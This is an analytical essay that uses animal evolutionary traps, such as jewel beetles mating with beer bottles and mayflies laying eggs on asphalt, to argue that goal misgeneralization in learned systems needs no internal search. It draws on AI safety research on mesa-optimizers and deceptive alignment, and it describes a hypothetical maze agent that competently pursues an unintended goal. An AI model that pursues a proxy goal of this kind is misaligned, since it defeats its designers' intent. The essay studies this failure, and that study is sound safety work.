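# Animal proxy failures as evidence that goal misgeneralization needs no internal search

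## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Male Australian jewel beetles try to mate with a type of brown beer bottle whose colour, size and dimpled base resemble the female's body. The two biologists who discovered this in Western Australia found that a male stayed on a bottle until they removed him, according to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013).

Biologists call such a case an evolutionary trap, in which a once reliable cue now leads an animal to choose something that lowers its fitness, roughly its success in leaving descendants. AI safety researchers describe a similar failure, goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns to do well in training, then stays competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that early discussions of this failure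 focused on one cause, a learned system that runs its own optimization process. The beetle does not appear to run such a process. If it doesn't, and if its behaviour is the same kind of failure, then a system can competently pursue the wrong goal without an internal optimizer.

### Selection, proxies and changed surroundings

Programmers build a machine-learning system by choosing a criterion and a procedure that adjusts the system until it scores well on that criterion, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the procedure the base optimizer and the criterion the base objective. The usual base optimizer is some form of gradient descent, which changes a network's numerical parameters in small steps, each in a direction that improves the score. In reinforcement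 learning, where a system acts and receives rewards, the base objective is generally the total reward the system can expect. The same terms roughly fit biology, with natural selection as the base optimizer and inclusive genetic fitness (an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting the copies its relatives carry) as the base objective.

A base optimizer selects mostly on results, so two systems that score equally well in training are equally good candidates, whatever produced their scores. It can therefore select a system that pursues a proxy, which is a cue or sub-goal that correlated with the base objective in the environment where the system was shaped but may not correlate with it elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies because they are often easier to learn than the real objective. Proxies may rest on simpler features or be denser, meaning they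 give feedback more often. For example, an animal eats every day, but its number of descendants takes a lifetime or more to settle.

Hubinger and colleagues add that proxies save computation. An organism that cared directly about spreading its genes would have to work out for itself that eating, cooperating and avoiding injury help to do so. They imagine a child who has to reason that a stubbed toe will slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Natural selection can make this reasoning unnecessary by building in the proxy. They make the point about organisms that plan, but it seems to apply at least as strongly to a reflex, which involves no reasoning.

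A proxy does little harm until the surroundings change. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a system was shaped and those in which it now acts. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalizes the relevant kind of shift. It assumes a set of possible environments, a true goal and a proxy goal, and calls an environment distinguishing if the two goals favour different behaviour there. Distinguishing environments make up a fraction α of the training environments and a larger fraction β of those the system meets later. The case of most interest has α very close to zero, so that training hardly ever separates the two goals, and β very close to one.

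The beetle fits the first half of this definition better than the second. Before there were bottles, a large, brown, dimpled object in a male's path was presumably almost always a female, so α was tiny. β now depends on how many bottles lie about, and for most beetles it may still be small. The definition places conditions only on environments and goals, not on what happens inside the system.

### What counts as an optimizer

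That condition comes from the 2019 paper, in which Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Learning algorithms qualify because they search through possible parameter settings, and planning algorithms also qualify.

On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its behaviour alone. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which is good at keeping water in a bottle but runs no search. The designer did the searching, by considering possible tools and picking one that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues also count most image classifiers as non-optimizers, because training optimizes them for low error but they do not optimize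 for anything themselves.

A base optimizer may sometimes produce a system that does its own search. For example, a neural network might learn to predict the outcomes of several plans and choose the plan with the best predicted outcome. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and they call the criterion it uses to choose plans its mesa-objective. Programmers don't specify the mesa-objective. It is whatever criterion happened to produce good results in training, so it may differ from the base objective. A table that stores a separately learned output for every input does no search, so it can't be a mesa-optimizer, however well it performs.

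Many systems have no mesa-objective, so we need another term for what they seem to be after. A system's behavioural objective is the goal that best describes what its behaviour achieves, whatever goes on inside it. Hubinger and colleagues define it formally as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, which means the reward function one would infer from observing everything the system does. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, because an observer can always write down an objective that gives 1 to whatever an object in fact does and 0 to everything else. Such an objective predicts nothing. For the beetle to support the argument, its behaviour has to fit a goal that predicts what it will do with objects it has not yet met.

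Hubinger and colleagues think optimizers are more likely to have behavioural objectives of this useful kind, because a search pushes every output in the same direction. In a footnote, they assume that search provides enough structure for coherent objectives. They consider this reasonable, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The argument from animals is an attempt to settle whether it is necessary.

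### Heuristics and search in evolution

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate their distinction. Most organisms, they write, are not trying to achieve anything. Plants, for example, carry out heuristics already set by natural selection. Humans also follow heuristics, but part of their behaviour comes from goal-directed search in the brain. This is why they can do things entirely new to the evolutionary process, such as building computers. It is also why they can do badly by evolution's standard, since people do not generally care how common their alleles (gene variants) are in the population, and some decide not to have children.

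A small model in the same paper suggests when natural selection or training should favour search over heuristics. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to cut the set of candidate policies in half. Suppose that an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and that the base optimizer has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a system that supplies x bits of search in whatever situation it meets. The rest goes into ready-made heuristics, which have to cover all N situations. The total for each situation is then

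(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a brain that supplies 5 bits of search in each situation uses 100 of those bits. With 10 kinds of situation, heuristics alone provide 100 bits for each, while the searching brain gets 90 + 5 = 95, so search does worse. With 100 kinds, heuristics alone provide 10 bits for each and the searching brain gets 9 + 5 = 14, so search does better. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it gives some reason to expect that animals that face few kinds of situation will rely on fixed responses.

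It is not entirely clear from their text whether a beetle is such an animal. In one passage they contrast plants with humans. In another they write that animals with nervous systems can perform "their own optimization" on information from their surroundings, and a beetle has a nervous system. In *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a popular account of the same paper, the blogger Scott Alexander instead describes insects as only executing behaviours that evolution gave them. His example is an imaginary insect that mates with anything bearing a red dot and so ends up courting the Japanese flag. The example illustrates the idea but is not evidence for it.

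### Goal misgeneralization and capability failure

Not every failure in a new setting involves a wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary agent that learns to navigate mazes. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. Heading for doors and heading for red things therefore earn the same reward. The agent then enters mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors.

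The agent may reliably go to the blue doors, in which case it has learned what its designers wanted. It may instead reliably go to the red objects, navigating each maze as skilfully as before. This is goal misgeneralization, in which the skill carries over to the new setting without the intended goal. Or it may wander, get stuck and reach nothing in particular, which is capability failure. The authors present the agent as a mesa-optimizer, but the example would be the same if the agent merely followed walls and turned towards anything red it saw.

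*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines its subject without requiring internal search. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a learned program competently pursues an undesired goal that led to good performance in training but leads to bad performance in new situations. The program need not represent the goal internally or desire to pursue it. The paper treats mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization and states that the failure can also occur without explicit search. Langosco and colleagues hold the same view. The conclusion of the argument from animals is therefore already familiar in the field, but the animals are meant to provide actual examples of what the definition allows.

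How much the animal cases can contribute depends on the definition of "optimizer". Langosco and colleagues concede that goal misgeneralization and misaligned mesa-optimization may turn out to be the same thing if mesa-optimization is defined broadly enough. If every system whose behaviour fits a goal counted as an optimizer, the beetle would be one too, and the argument would fail by definition. The argument therefore needs the narrow definition from 2019.

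Some people think that definition is too narrow to be useful. In the online post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, Matthew Barnett objects that it excludes even humans, the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, because a brain making a decision usually weighs at most three or four alternatives and probably has no explicit objective function to weigh them against. One of the 2019 paper's co-authors replied that the term had combined two claims, and was happy to drop the first, that agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the second, that an agent's goals generally differ from the criterion by which it was selected. The beetle is a proposed example of the second claim, even though it is not well described as an optimizer.

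### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some animals produce certain behaviour without internal search.
2. Natural selection shaped that behaviour for its effect on fitness.
3. In new surroundings, the same behaviour competently pursues something other than fitness.
4. Competent pursuit, in a new setting, of a goal other than the one a system was selected for is goal misgeneralization.

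Therefore internal search is not necessary for goal misgeneralization.

The argument is meant to refute the claim that every case of goal misgeneralization involves internal search. That takes one sound counterexample, rather than a long list of doubtful ones. The premises must all be true of the same behaviour in the same animal, so evidence that a plant lacks search can't be combined with evidence that a human is competent.

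Premise 2 is the least controversial. Premise 1 is an empirical claim about nervous systems, and the remark about animals' own optimization is already a reason not to accept it without evidence. A critic of premise 3 can say that the beetle has the right goal but fails to recognize a female, which would make this a capability failure. Premise 4 extends a concept that Shah and colleagues framed for learning systems to a response that the individual beetle may never have learned. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution an "evocative analogy" and only to some extent an existence proof.

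Barnett makes an argument of the same form about humans instead of the beetle: if humans are not mesa-optimizers, and humans are dangerous, then dangerous behaviour does not require mesa-optimization. This argument depends on the contentious premise that people do not search. That premise is easier to defend for the beetle, but the beetle example does not support the premise about danger.

The conclusion also doesn't establish how common such failures are. One beetle species is enough to show that goal misgeneralization without search is possible, even if nearly all other cases involve search. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their machine examples. They designed many of these to show the failure, so those examples provide little evidence about how likely it is in practice.

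A stronger thesis is that optimization strength determines how severe the consequences of goal misgeneralization are but does not affect whether it occurs. Optimization strength means how many options the learned system itself compares, and how well, before it acts. The claim about severity has support in the 2019 paper, where Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system that is not an optimizer might not push its objective so far that outcomes stop being good. In reply to Barnett's follow-up post, *Malign generalization without internal search*, Hubinger wrote that simple agents can show something like the failure, but that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk still seemed to need optimization, though Hubinger was "pretty uncertain about that".

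The part about occurrence needs its own evidence, and the argument from animals provides only a little. If the argument is sound, goal misgeneralization sometimes occurs in systems that do not search, but its rate could still rise or fall steeply as search gets stronger. Testing this would require varying the strength of search while keeping the proxies and the distribution shift the same. Comparing a beetle with a human being would not isolate the effect of search, because they differ in too many other ways.

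## In which animals has behaviour come apart from fitness, and how well is it documented?

The argument requires an animal that, in new surroundings, reliably does something that lowers its fitness. The best-known candidate is the jewel beetle, whose males try to mate with beer bottles, but the evidence comes from a few field observations in which no one measured the effect on the males' fitness. Mayflies that lay their eggs on roads are better documented. Turtle hatchlings, gulls offered giant eggs and birds that feed cuckoos each provide part of the required evidence.

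### How a trap forms

Animals usually have to choose before they can know the outcome. A bird picks a nest site weeks before it can tell whether predators will find the nest. Animals therefore choose by cues that are usually at least one step removed from the reason natural selection favoured the choice, as Robertson and Hutto (2006) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*. Selection can favour a response only to something the animal can detect at the time, and a simple cue is enough if good outcomes usually follow it.

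When people put up a lamp or lay a road, a cue can appear without the outcome it used to predict, and the animal still responds as its ancestors did. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) coined the term "evolutionary trap" for such cases in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*. Their definition covers any behavioural or life-history decision, from choosing a mate to timing a migration. An ecological trap is a narrower case, in which an animal chooses a poor habitat.

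A cue can stop predicting a good outcome in two ways. People may add a lure that gives off the same cue, while the real resource stays as good as it was. Or the benefit may disappear while the cue stays the same. Robertson and Hutto illustrate the second case with an imaginary forest where insect-eating birds settle wherever the leaves look fresh and green. Managers spray the forest, which removes the insects but doesn't change how the leaves look. Both changes can happen at once, for example if the spray also makes the leaves glisten and look greener.

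Some recent studies concern cues that no longer bring the benefit they once did, unlike the bottle, the road and the beach lamp, which are added lures. Lake sturgeon begin spawning in response to water temperature and the lunar cycle, and climate change can make these cues unreliable. Using experiments that exposed larvae to predators under different conditions, *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* (2026) linked the shift in spawning dates to lower survival. In *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* (2025), young reef fish settled on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their species were there. The paper calls this only a potential trap.

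Bad habitat does more damage if animals find it more attractive than good habitat. In what Robertson and Hutto call an equal-preference trap, good and bad habitats give off equally strong cues, and animals settle in both. In a severe trap, the bad habitat gives off a stronger cue and draws animals away from good habitat that is still available. Severe traps often involve a supernormal stimulus, an artificial cue that triggers a stronger response than the natural object the response evolved for.

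The response may persist for many generations. Robertson and Hutto note that a trap puts only slight selection pressure on the population if it covers little ground compared with the good habitat around it. Evolution may also be hard to detect when it does happen. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks under artificial light at night* (2025) describes the evidence for evolution in response to night lighting as limited, and suggests that ecological changes may be hiding some of it.

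### What a convincing case has to show

An animal in a bad place does not necessarily prefer it, since stronger rivals may have driven it out of a better one. Robertson and Hutto therefore set three requirements. Researchers must show that the animals prefer one option or like both equally. They must measure survival, reproduction or a reasonable substitute under each option. They must also show that the animals do worse under the option they prefer, or under one of the two if they like both equally.

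Few studies had met this standard by 2006. Robertson and Hutto found 45 papers that claimed to show an ecological trap or had been cited as showing one. Only eight contained a reasonable measure of preference. Eighteen relied on the density of nests, territories or animals, which can be high even in habitat the animals don't prefer. Five papers met all three requirements, and two of these had no replication.

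Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, searched 594 papers and found 43 that clearly demonstrated an evolutionary trap in species whose conservation status is known, covering 100 species in total. About half of the species were endangered, but they could not tell whether traps had made these species rare or whether researchers tend to study rare animals. The review is good evidence that traps occur in many kinds of animal, but it doesn't show what share of species they affect.

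Experiments on an Australian midge show why it is important to measure both where animals prefer to lay eggs and how well their offspring survive. Hale, Colombo and colleagues (2019), in *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, put 25 to 30 adults at a time into cages with four dishes of water, each from a different urban wetland, and counted the egg masses in each dish. The females preferred water from the wetlands with more metal pollution, but eggs and larvae survived just as well in that water. The females partly avoided the saltiest water but still laid some eggs in it, and there fewer eggs hatched, fewer larvae survived and fewer adults emerged. Egg counts alone would probably have raised concern about the metals rather than the salt.

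### Jewel beetles on bottles

The bottle case comes from a two-page field note that Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz published in 1983. As KUNC retells it, they found a male beetle clinging to a discarded "stubbie", a squat brown beer bottle, and then found three more stubbies, two with males on them. To test the attraction, they set four bottles side by side in the open where passing beetles could see them. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and in all they saw six males mount bottles. One male kept trying to mate while ants bit his genitals. The beer did not attract the males, because the bottles had long been dry and the males did not gather at the open end.

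The proposed mating cue is the female's large, golden-brown, bumpy surface. Females cannot fly, according to National Geographic's *Jewel beetles misplaced affection has deadly consequences*. A flying male that landed on anything with these features would normally have found a mate. This changed when brewers made beer bottles with the same features and drivers threw them out of their cars.

The experiment used only one kind of bottle, so it can't separate the effect of colour from that of size or bumps. According to Scientific American's *Ignobel prize winner the beetle and the beer bottle*, wine bottles of a different brown drew no beetles, which suggests that colour matters. *Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson, 1879* (Weir, 2008) mentions a male that a photographer found on a piece of orange peel in 1981. *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles* (Mitchell, 2016) reports that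 rangers putting up road signs in a Western Australian national park saw dozens of males trying to mate with fluorescent orange equipment, including traffic cones and safety vests. A safety vest has the wrong size and texture for a female beetle, so a bright orange-brown colour may be enough to attract males. But these are chance observations, and the rangers were still planning a study to find out what attracted the beetles.

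Male beetles may rely on scent as well as sight. Bellamy and Weir (2008), in *The reinstatement of Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson 1879*, pass on a correspondent's report that males fly to females that sit still in foliage and release pheromones. If males usually find females by scent, a male on a bottle may have followed a secondary cue because he had not smelled a female.

It is also unclear whether males prefer bottles to females. Robertson and Blumstein write that males mobbed the bottles and ignored fertile females nearby, but KUNC's account of the experiment mentions no females near the bottles. Researchers could test this fairly by offering a male a bottle and a female at the same time.

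Accounts disagree even more about the harm to the beetles. KUNC reports that the beer bottles had a noticeable effect on the population, that many males died in the sun without leaving offspring, and that brewers removed the bumps from the bottles to protect the beetles. Mitchell writes that the bottles were thought to affect reproduction but not to threaten the species, because vast areas of bush had no bottles, and treats the story about the brewers' motive as a rumour. Robertson and Blumstein say that the new design ended the trap, but do not say that the brewers intended this. None of the three gives a count of lost matings or a population estimate from before and after the change. Robertson and Blumstein call the beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, but Weir identifies the beetle in the original reports as *J. saundersii*.

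Mating with a bottle produces no offspring, but it is uncertain whether a male beetle would have found a female in the same hours without the bottle. If he would not have, he lost little besides energy, though he may have been more exposed to ants. The beetle is therefore good evidence that a response can be persistently directed at the wrong object, but weak evidence about how much this reduces fitness.

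### Mayflies on asphalt

Mayflies spend their early life in water and have only a short adult life in which to mate and lay eggs. They find water using polarized light, whose waves vibrate mainly in one plane. Smooth water reflects a lot of horizontally polarized light, and few other things in nature do. But dark, smooth artificial surfaces such as asphalt, car paint and plastic sheeting also reflect it.

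Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, studied six mayfly species over two years at a mountain creek near Budapest, with an asphalt road a few metres from the water. After mating, some females returned to the creek and others laid their eggs on the road. They laid eggs even on completely dry asphalt, which counts against entomologists' suggestion that wet roads attract mayflies by shining like water. Another suggestion was that swarms use roads as landmarks, but mayflies do not normally lay eggs on their landmarks. The females flew the same egg-laying patterns over the road as over water, and they gathered above the darkest and smoothest patches.

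To find out which property of the road attracted the mayflies, the researchers laid one-by-two-metre sheets of different materials on it and changed their order at random. On several evenings they repeatedly counted how many mayflies landed on a ten-centimetre square of each sheet in 30 seconds. The total counts for each evening were as follows.

| Species and date | Shiny black plastic | Other surfaces |
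|---|---|---|
| *Rhithrogena semicolorata*, 23 May 1996 | 530 | shiny white plastic 9, aluminium foil 4 |
| *Epeorus silvicola*, 3 June 1996 | 117 | shiny white plastic 2, aluminium foil 0 |
| *Rhithrogena semicolorata*, 17 June 1996 | 217 | slightly shiny black cloth 38, matt white cloth 3 |
| *Epeorus silvicola*, 6 May 1997 | 241 | matt black cloth 1, matt white cloth 0 |

Some insects may have been counted more than once, but the differences are far too large for repeat counts to explain. Only one mayfly landed on the matt black cloth, which was dark but not shiny, so darkness alone does not attract them. Shininess alone does not either, since they ignored the foil and the white plastic. Heat does not explain the differences, because the test surfaces whose temperatures were measured were equally warm. The slightly shiny black cloth reflected weakly polarized light and drew an intermediate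 number.

*Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* (2020) reports a similar result from a later experiment with another mayfly species, *Ephemera danica*. Over 49 intervals of 14 minutes each, smooth black plastic drew the most landings. A matt black surface with the microscopic texture of a rose petal drew practically none, and the same surface under glass fell in between. Many of the mayflies that landed late in the evening were females carrying eggs, and some laid their eggs on the test surfaces.

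The harm to fitness is easier to establish here than for the beetle. Kriska and colleagues state that one female's packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs and that none laid on asphalt survive. They did not run a hatching experiment, but there is little reason to doubt the claim, because the eggs need water. *Unexpected Attraction of Polarotactic Water-Leaving Insects to Matt Black Car Surfaces* (2014) likewise reports that egg batches on cars soon dry out. A female has at most a few days to lay, so she can lose nearly all her offspring by landing in the wrong place once.

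The landing counts compare artificial surfaces with one another and not with the creek, so they identify the cue but do not show how many females would choose a road over water. Robertson and Hutto still rate this as one of the three strongest cases in their review and call it a severe trap, because asphalt reflects polarized light more evenly than a stream does. That is a reasonable inference from optics, but a direct choice between road and water would be better evidence. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (2015) cites a record of 1.5 million mayflies on one illuminated road surface in a single night, though the lamps had helped to attract them, so polarization was not the only cause.

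Hale and colleagues describe water insects on polarizing surfaces as perhaps the most compelling ecological traps known. Newer work suggests that the mayfly result does not extend to every insect that looks for water. Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues set out four trays at each of 20 sites in western Mexico (*Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, 2026). Two trays polarized light strongly and two weakly, and one of each pair held water, so the researchers could separate the effect of polarization from that of water. Some species favoured the strongly polarizing trays, others favoured water or colour, and most species at the sites did not come to the trays.

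The same researchers expected species in more built-up places to have become warier of artificial surfaces, but found few differences along the gradient from a nature reserve to a town. They offer several possible explanations, including weak selection and a reliance on other cues that already protected the insects. The study provides less evidence about lost eggs. It recorded perching, patrolling and fighting, and its analysis excluded females because only six of the 136 insects observed were female.

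Artificial surfaces can attract insects more than water does, which may be because they polarize light more strongly. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues write that natural water polarizes 30 to 70 per cent of the light it reflects, while artificial surfaces commonly polarize 80 to 99 per cent. An insect that flies towards the most strongly polarized light will therefore choose a car over a pond. *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite* (2024) reports a similar preference in mantids infected with nematomorphs, or horsehair worms, which grow inside mantids and need their hosts to enter water. Across 30 Japanese water bodies, permanent waters polarized light more strongly than temporary ones, at 38 against 13 per cent on average. Infected mantids offered two lights tended to choose the more strongly polarized one, in tests that went up to 100 per cent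 polarization. This preference would have led them to permanent water in the past, but might now lead them to artificial surfaces.

### Turtle hatchlings and artificial light

Sea turtle hatchlings usually emerge from their nests on the beach at night. Robertson and Hutto describe how the hatchlings find the sea by light from the open horizon, which reliably indicates the direction of the water on a dark coast. When lamps on beachfront buildings make the land side brighter, hatchlings crawl inland, where few are likely to survive.

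Robertson and Blumstein list the causes of death as predators, human activity, exhaustion and dehydration. They recommend fewer lamps, shades that direct light downwards, and lamps with longer wavelengths. The advice on wavelength fits experiments by Mrosovsky and Carr (1967), who found that green turtle hatchlings tested on their nesting beaches preferred short wavelengths. Because the response depends on wavelength, a lamp can look bright to a person without being equally attractive to a hatchling. Adult females, by contrast, avoid lamp-lit beaches when they come ashore to lay.

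This case has an advantage over the beetle as a test of the argument. The hatchling's goal is easy to identify from its behaviour, because researchers can record the direction it crawls and compare it with the direction of the sea. Its errors are also consistent, since it heads for the lamp instead of wandering.

The two reviews give no death rates, though. Robertson and Hutto use sea turtle hatchlings only as an illustration, and none of the 45 papers they assessed is about these hatchlings. Most hatchlings that reach the sea die young, so crawling inland reduces their chance of reaching adulthood from small to practically none. That may still be a large proportional loss, but a count of dead hatchlings on a road would not measure it.

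### Gulls and oversized eggs

The classic examples of supernormal stimuli come from experiments with birds' eggs. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the modern study of animal behaviour, describes oystercatchers choosing between an egg of their own, a larger gull's egg and a model far bigger than either. The birds mostly chose the model, although they could not sit on it properly.

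Baerends and Drent studied herring gulls more systematically in *The Herring Gull and Its Egg* (1982). A gull that finds an egg on the rim of its nest will roll it back in. The researchers placed two model eggs on the rim and recorded which one the gull retrieved first. Gulls tend to favour one side of the nest, so the researchers measured how attractive a model was by whether it could draw a gull to its less favoured side. The gulls preferred larger eggs, including some well above the natural size.

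A gull's preference for larger eggs would normally do no harm, because its nest contains no giant ones. Larger natural eggs may also hold healthier chicks. Selection could not remove a preference for giant eggs because they never occurred. The experimenters made them deliberately to create a case where the preference no longer served fitness.

These experiments are much better controlled than the field note on the beetle, but they measured choices, not fitness. A gull that spends a few minutes with a wooden egg loses almost nothing. The experiments show how a response can extend beyond the range in which it evolved, but not that this has reduced any wild bird's fitness.

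Studies of other birds have measured both preference and breeding success. Robertson and Blumstein cite work showing that songbirds favour large nest boxes even though they raise fewer young in them. Robertson and Hutto describe an experiment in which researchers cut patches in a forest to see where indigo buntings, small North American songbirds, would settle. Older males, which tend to get the places they want, held territories in patches with more forest edge. Nests near the edges did worse, probably because predators also like edges. The experiment therefore changed both the cue that attracted the birds and the danger to their nests.

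The gull's simple-looking response and the bunting's measured loss come from different cases and should not be combined into one. A bunting chooses a territory over days and may weigh several things, so its choice is less obviously a reflex.

### Lures that other species have shaped

A road resembles water by accident, but natural selection shaped a cuckoo chick's behaviour to get food from its hosts. Biologists call the chick's behaviour sensory exploitation, in which one animal's signal uses a response that evolved in another for a different purpose.

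The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds such as reed warblers. The cuckoo chick pushes out the hosts' eggs or young, and the hosts feed it until it is much larger than they are. Parent birds adjust how much food they bring according to the open mouths they see and the begging calls they hear. In a normal nest, these signals depend on how many chicks there are and how hungry the chicks are.

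In *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls that mimic a brood*, Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) put single blackbird or song thrush chicks, which are about the size of a cuckoo chick, into reed warbler nests. The warblers brought these chicks less food than they bring to a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker next to the nest played the begging calls of either a cuckoo or a whole brood of reed warblers, the warblers brought as much food as they would to a cuckoo. A cuckoo chick thus gets enough food partly by sounding like several chicks.

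The hosts suffer a severe loss, mostly before the feeding, when the cuckoo chick empties the nest. Feeding the chick then takes effort and time that the parents might have put into another brood. The playback experiment measured only how much food the warblers brought, so the size of this further loss has to be inferred.

The cuckoo case also fits the idea of changed surroundings less well than the road case does. Reed warblers have lived with cuckoos for many generations, so their feeding behaviour evolved partly in nests that contained cuckoos. In the notation of the previous section, α is not close to zero. The behaviour may have survived because a parent that became too suspicious of begging could starve its own young. In that case, selection has had time to correct the behaviour but has not produced a correction without much risk to the warblers' own young. This explanation differs from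 the one for the beetle, which had never met a bottle.

An exploited animal sometimes evolves a defence. *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication* (Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues, 2024) describes one example in splitfins, a group of Mexican fishes. Males have a yellow band on the tail that looks like the damselfly larvae females eat. The band attracts females, but they catch less real prey when it distracts them. Over time, females became harder to attract, males evolved showier bands, and females eventually stopped treating the band as food. They now seem to use it to judge a male's quality, since the band takes resources to produce. The bottles and roads that attract insects do not evolve in response, although an insect population could still evolve to avoid them.

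Not every exploited response remains harmful. Sea lampreys migrating up a river follow the smell of larvae, which indicates a suitable stream for spawning. Mature males release one of the same chemicals and attract females with it. Spawning females can tell the two smells apart by a second chemical, which larvae release in larger amounts. Fissette and colleagues tested whether females also make this distinction while still migrating. They released females about 250 metres downstream of an island and put synthetic versions of the two smells into the channels on either side. Of 140 females, 31 swam up and entered a channel, and they showed no preference. Females did prefer the larval smell when the complete natural smells were used, so they may be using other chemicals as well. Once a female is ready to spawn, she has at most about a week to find a mate, and following the male's signal probably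 helps her find one in time.

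## Do these animals really act without internal search?

The studies of beetles on bottles and mayflies on roads measured what attracts the insects. They did not test for planning, so although the insects seem to act by reflex, premise 1 of the argument still needs support. That premise is that some animals produce certain behaviour without first comparing possible actions internally. A bad choice is not enough to establish it, because an animal that plans can also choose badly when its information is wrong. Better evidence comes from experiments that separate what an animal knows about an outcome from its tendency to respond to a cue.

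### Does the animal take the outcome into account?

Psychologists can use a test called outcome devaluation to find out why a rat presses a lever for food. They make the food less appealing. If the rat presses because it expects the food and wants it, it should now press less. But if the lever simply triggers pressing, the rat should carry on as before, at least until it has tasted the food again.

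*Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes an early experiment by the psychologist Adams. Rats learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then made them dislike the reward by pairing it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and tested them at the lever again. No reward arrived during this test, so the rats could not learn from pressing that the lever now led to something unpleasant. A rat that pressed less had to combine two things it already knew, that the lever produced this reward and that the reward was now bad.

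Rats with moderate training did press less, but rats whose training continued long after they mastered the task kept pressing. Smith and Graybiel treat this persistence as a defining feature of habit. They add that habits also form without extra training if rewards come at varying intervals, which loosens the link between each press and its result. Premise 1 therefore has to be about a particular behaviour rather than a whole species, since the same movement may depend on the expected outcome in one animal but not in another with a different history.

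Insects can also take account of a reward's current value. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* (Mizunami, 2021) reviews experiments in which thirsty crickets smelled an odour just before receiving a drop of water. After four such pairings the crickets preferred that odour to another, but not if they drank their fill before the test. After four pairings a day for three days, they explored the odour even when they had drunk their fill. Twelve pairings on a single day did not have the full effect, so the spacing of the pairings mattered as well as the number. Honeybees and fruit flies also respond less to an odour when the reward it signals has lost its value.

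These results make it risky to assume that an insect never consults the value of an outcome, but they do not show that crickets search. In Mizunami's model, the odour excites one set of neurons that drives the response and another that signals the value of water, and at first the response needs both. The second set stops firing when the cricket is no longer thirsty. Long training strengthens the first pathway until it works alone. Consistent with this, a drug that blocks the value signal abolished the response after short training but not after long training. The model contains a gate that can switch a response off, but nothing that compares one possible action with another. An animal that keeps responding after devaluation is probably not consulting the outcome, but one that stops responding is not necessarily searching, since it may have only a gate.

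### Spiders that choose a route before they set off

A detour is harder to explain this way, because the animal has to begin by moving away from what it wants. *Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by a roundabout path. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a *Portia* on top of a small tower could see two displays, one of dead spiders, used as lures, and one of leaf pieces. A separate walkway led to each display. The apparatus stood in water, which *Portia* avoids, so the spider had to climb down, walk away from the lures and find the foot of the correct walkway.

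The experimenters removed the lures and leaves once the spider had left the tower, so it could no longer steer by looking at the prey. Of the spiders that chose a walkway, 251 chose the correct one and 15 chose the wrong one. Each spider took part in one trial and had never seen the apparatus, which rules out trial and error. *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (Cross and Jackson, 2016) reports a related experiment in which all 15 species tested chose correctly more often than not, although some spiders had to walk past the wrong walkway first.

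It is less certain that a spider compares two whole routes. It might trace the walkway with its eyes from the prey back to its starting point and remember only that point. But *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (Cross and Jackson, 2019) suggests a more flexible process. In its experiment, a causeway sometimes led straight to the lures. Spiders that had seen prey tended to take the causeway when there was one and the detour when there was not. Spiders that had seen only leaves never took the detour. The choice depended on both what lay at the end and which routes were open, which internal search would explain well.

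*Portia* also seems to remember what it is hunting. In another experiment that Cross and colleagues review, a shutter hid a lure for 90 seconds just before the spider could attack. Fewer spiders attacked if the lure's species or colour had changed, but changing its orientation made no clear difference.

*Portia* shows that neither a beetle's small brain nor its innate behaviour is enough to establish premise 1. *Portia* can plan, yet biologists estimate that even much larger spiders have only tens of thousands of neurons. Cross and colleagues conclude that this planning is innate, since the spider needs no practice with the problem. Natural selection can build in a capacity to plan as well as a fixed response, so instinctive behaviour can still involve search.

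### The goose and the wasp

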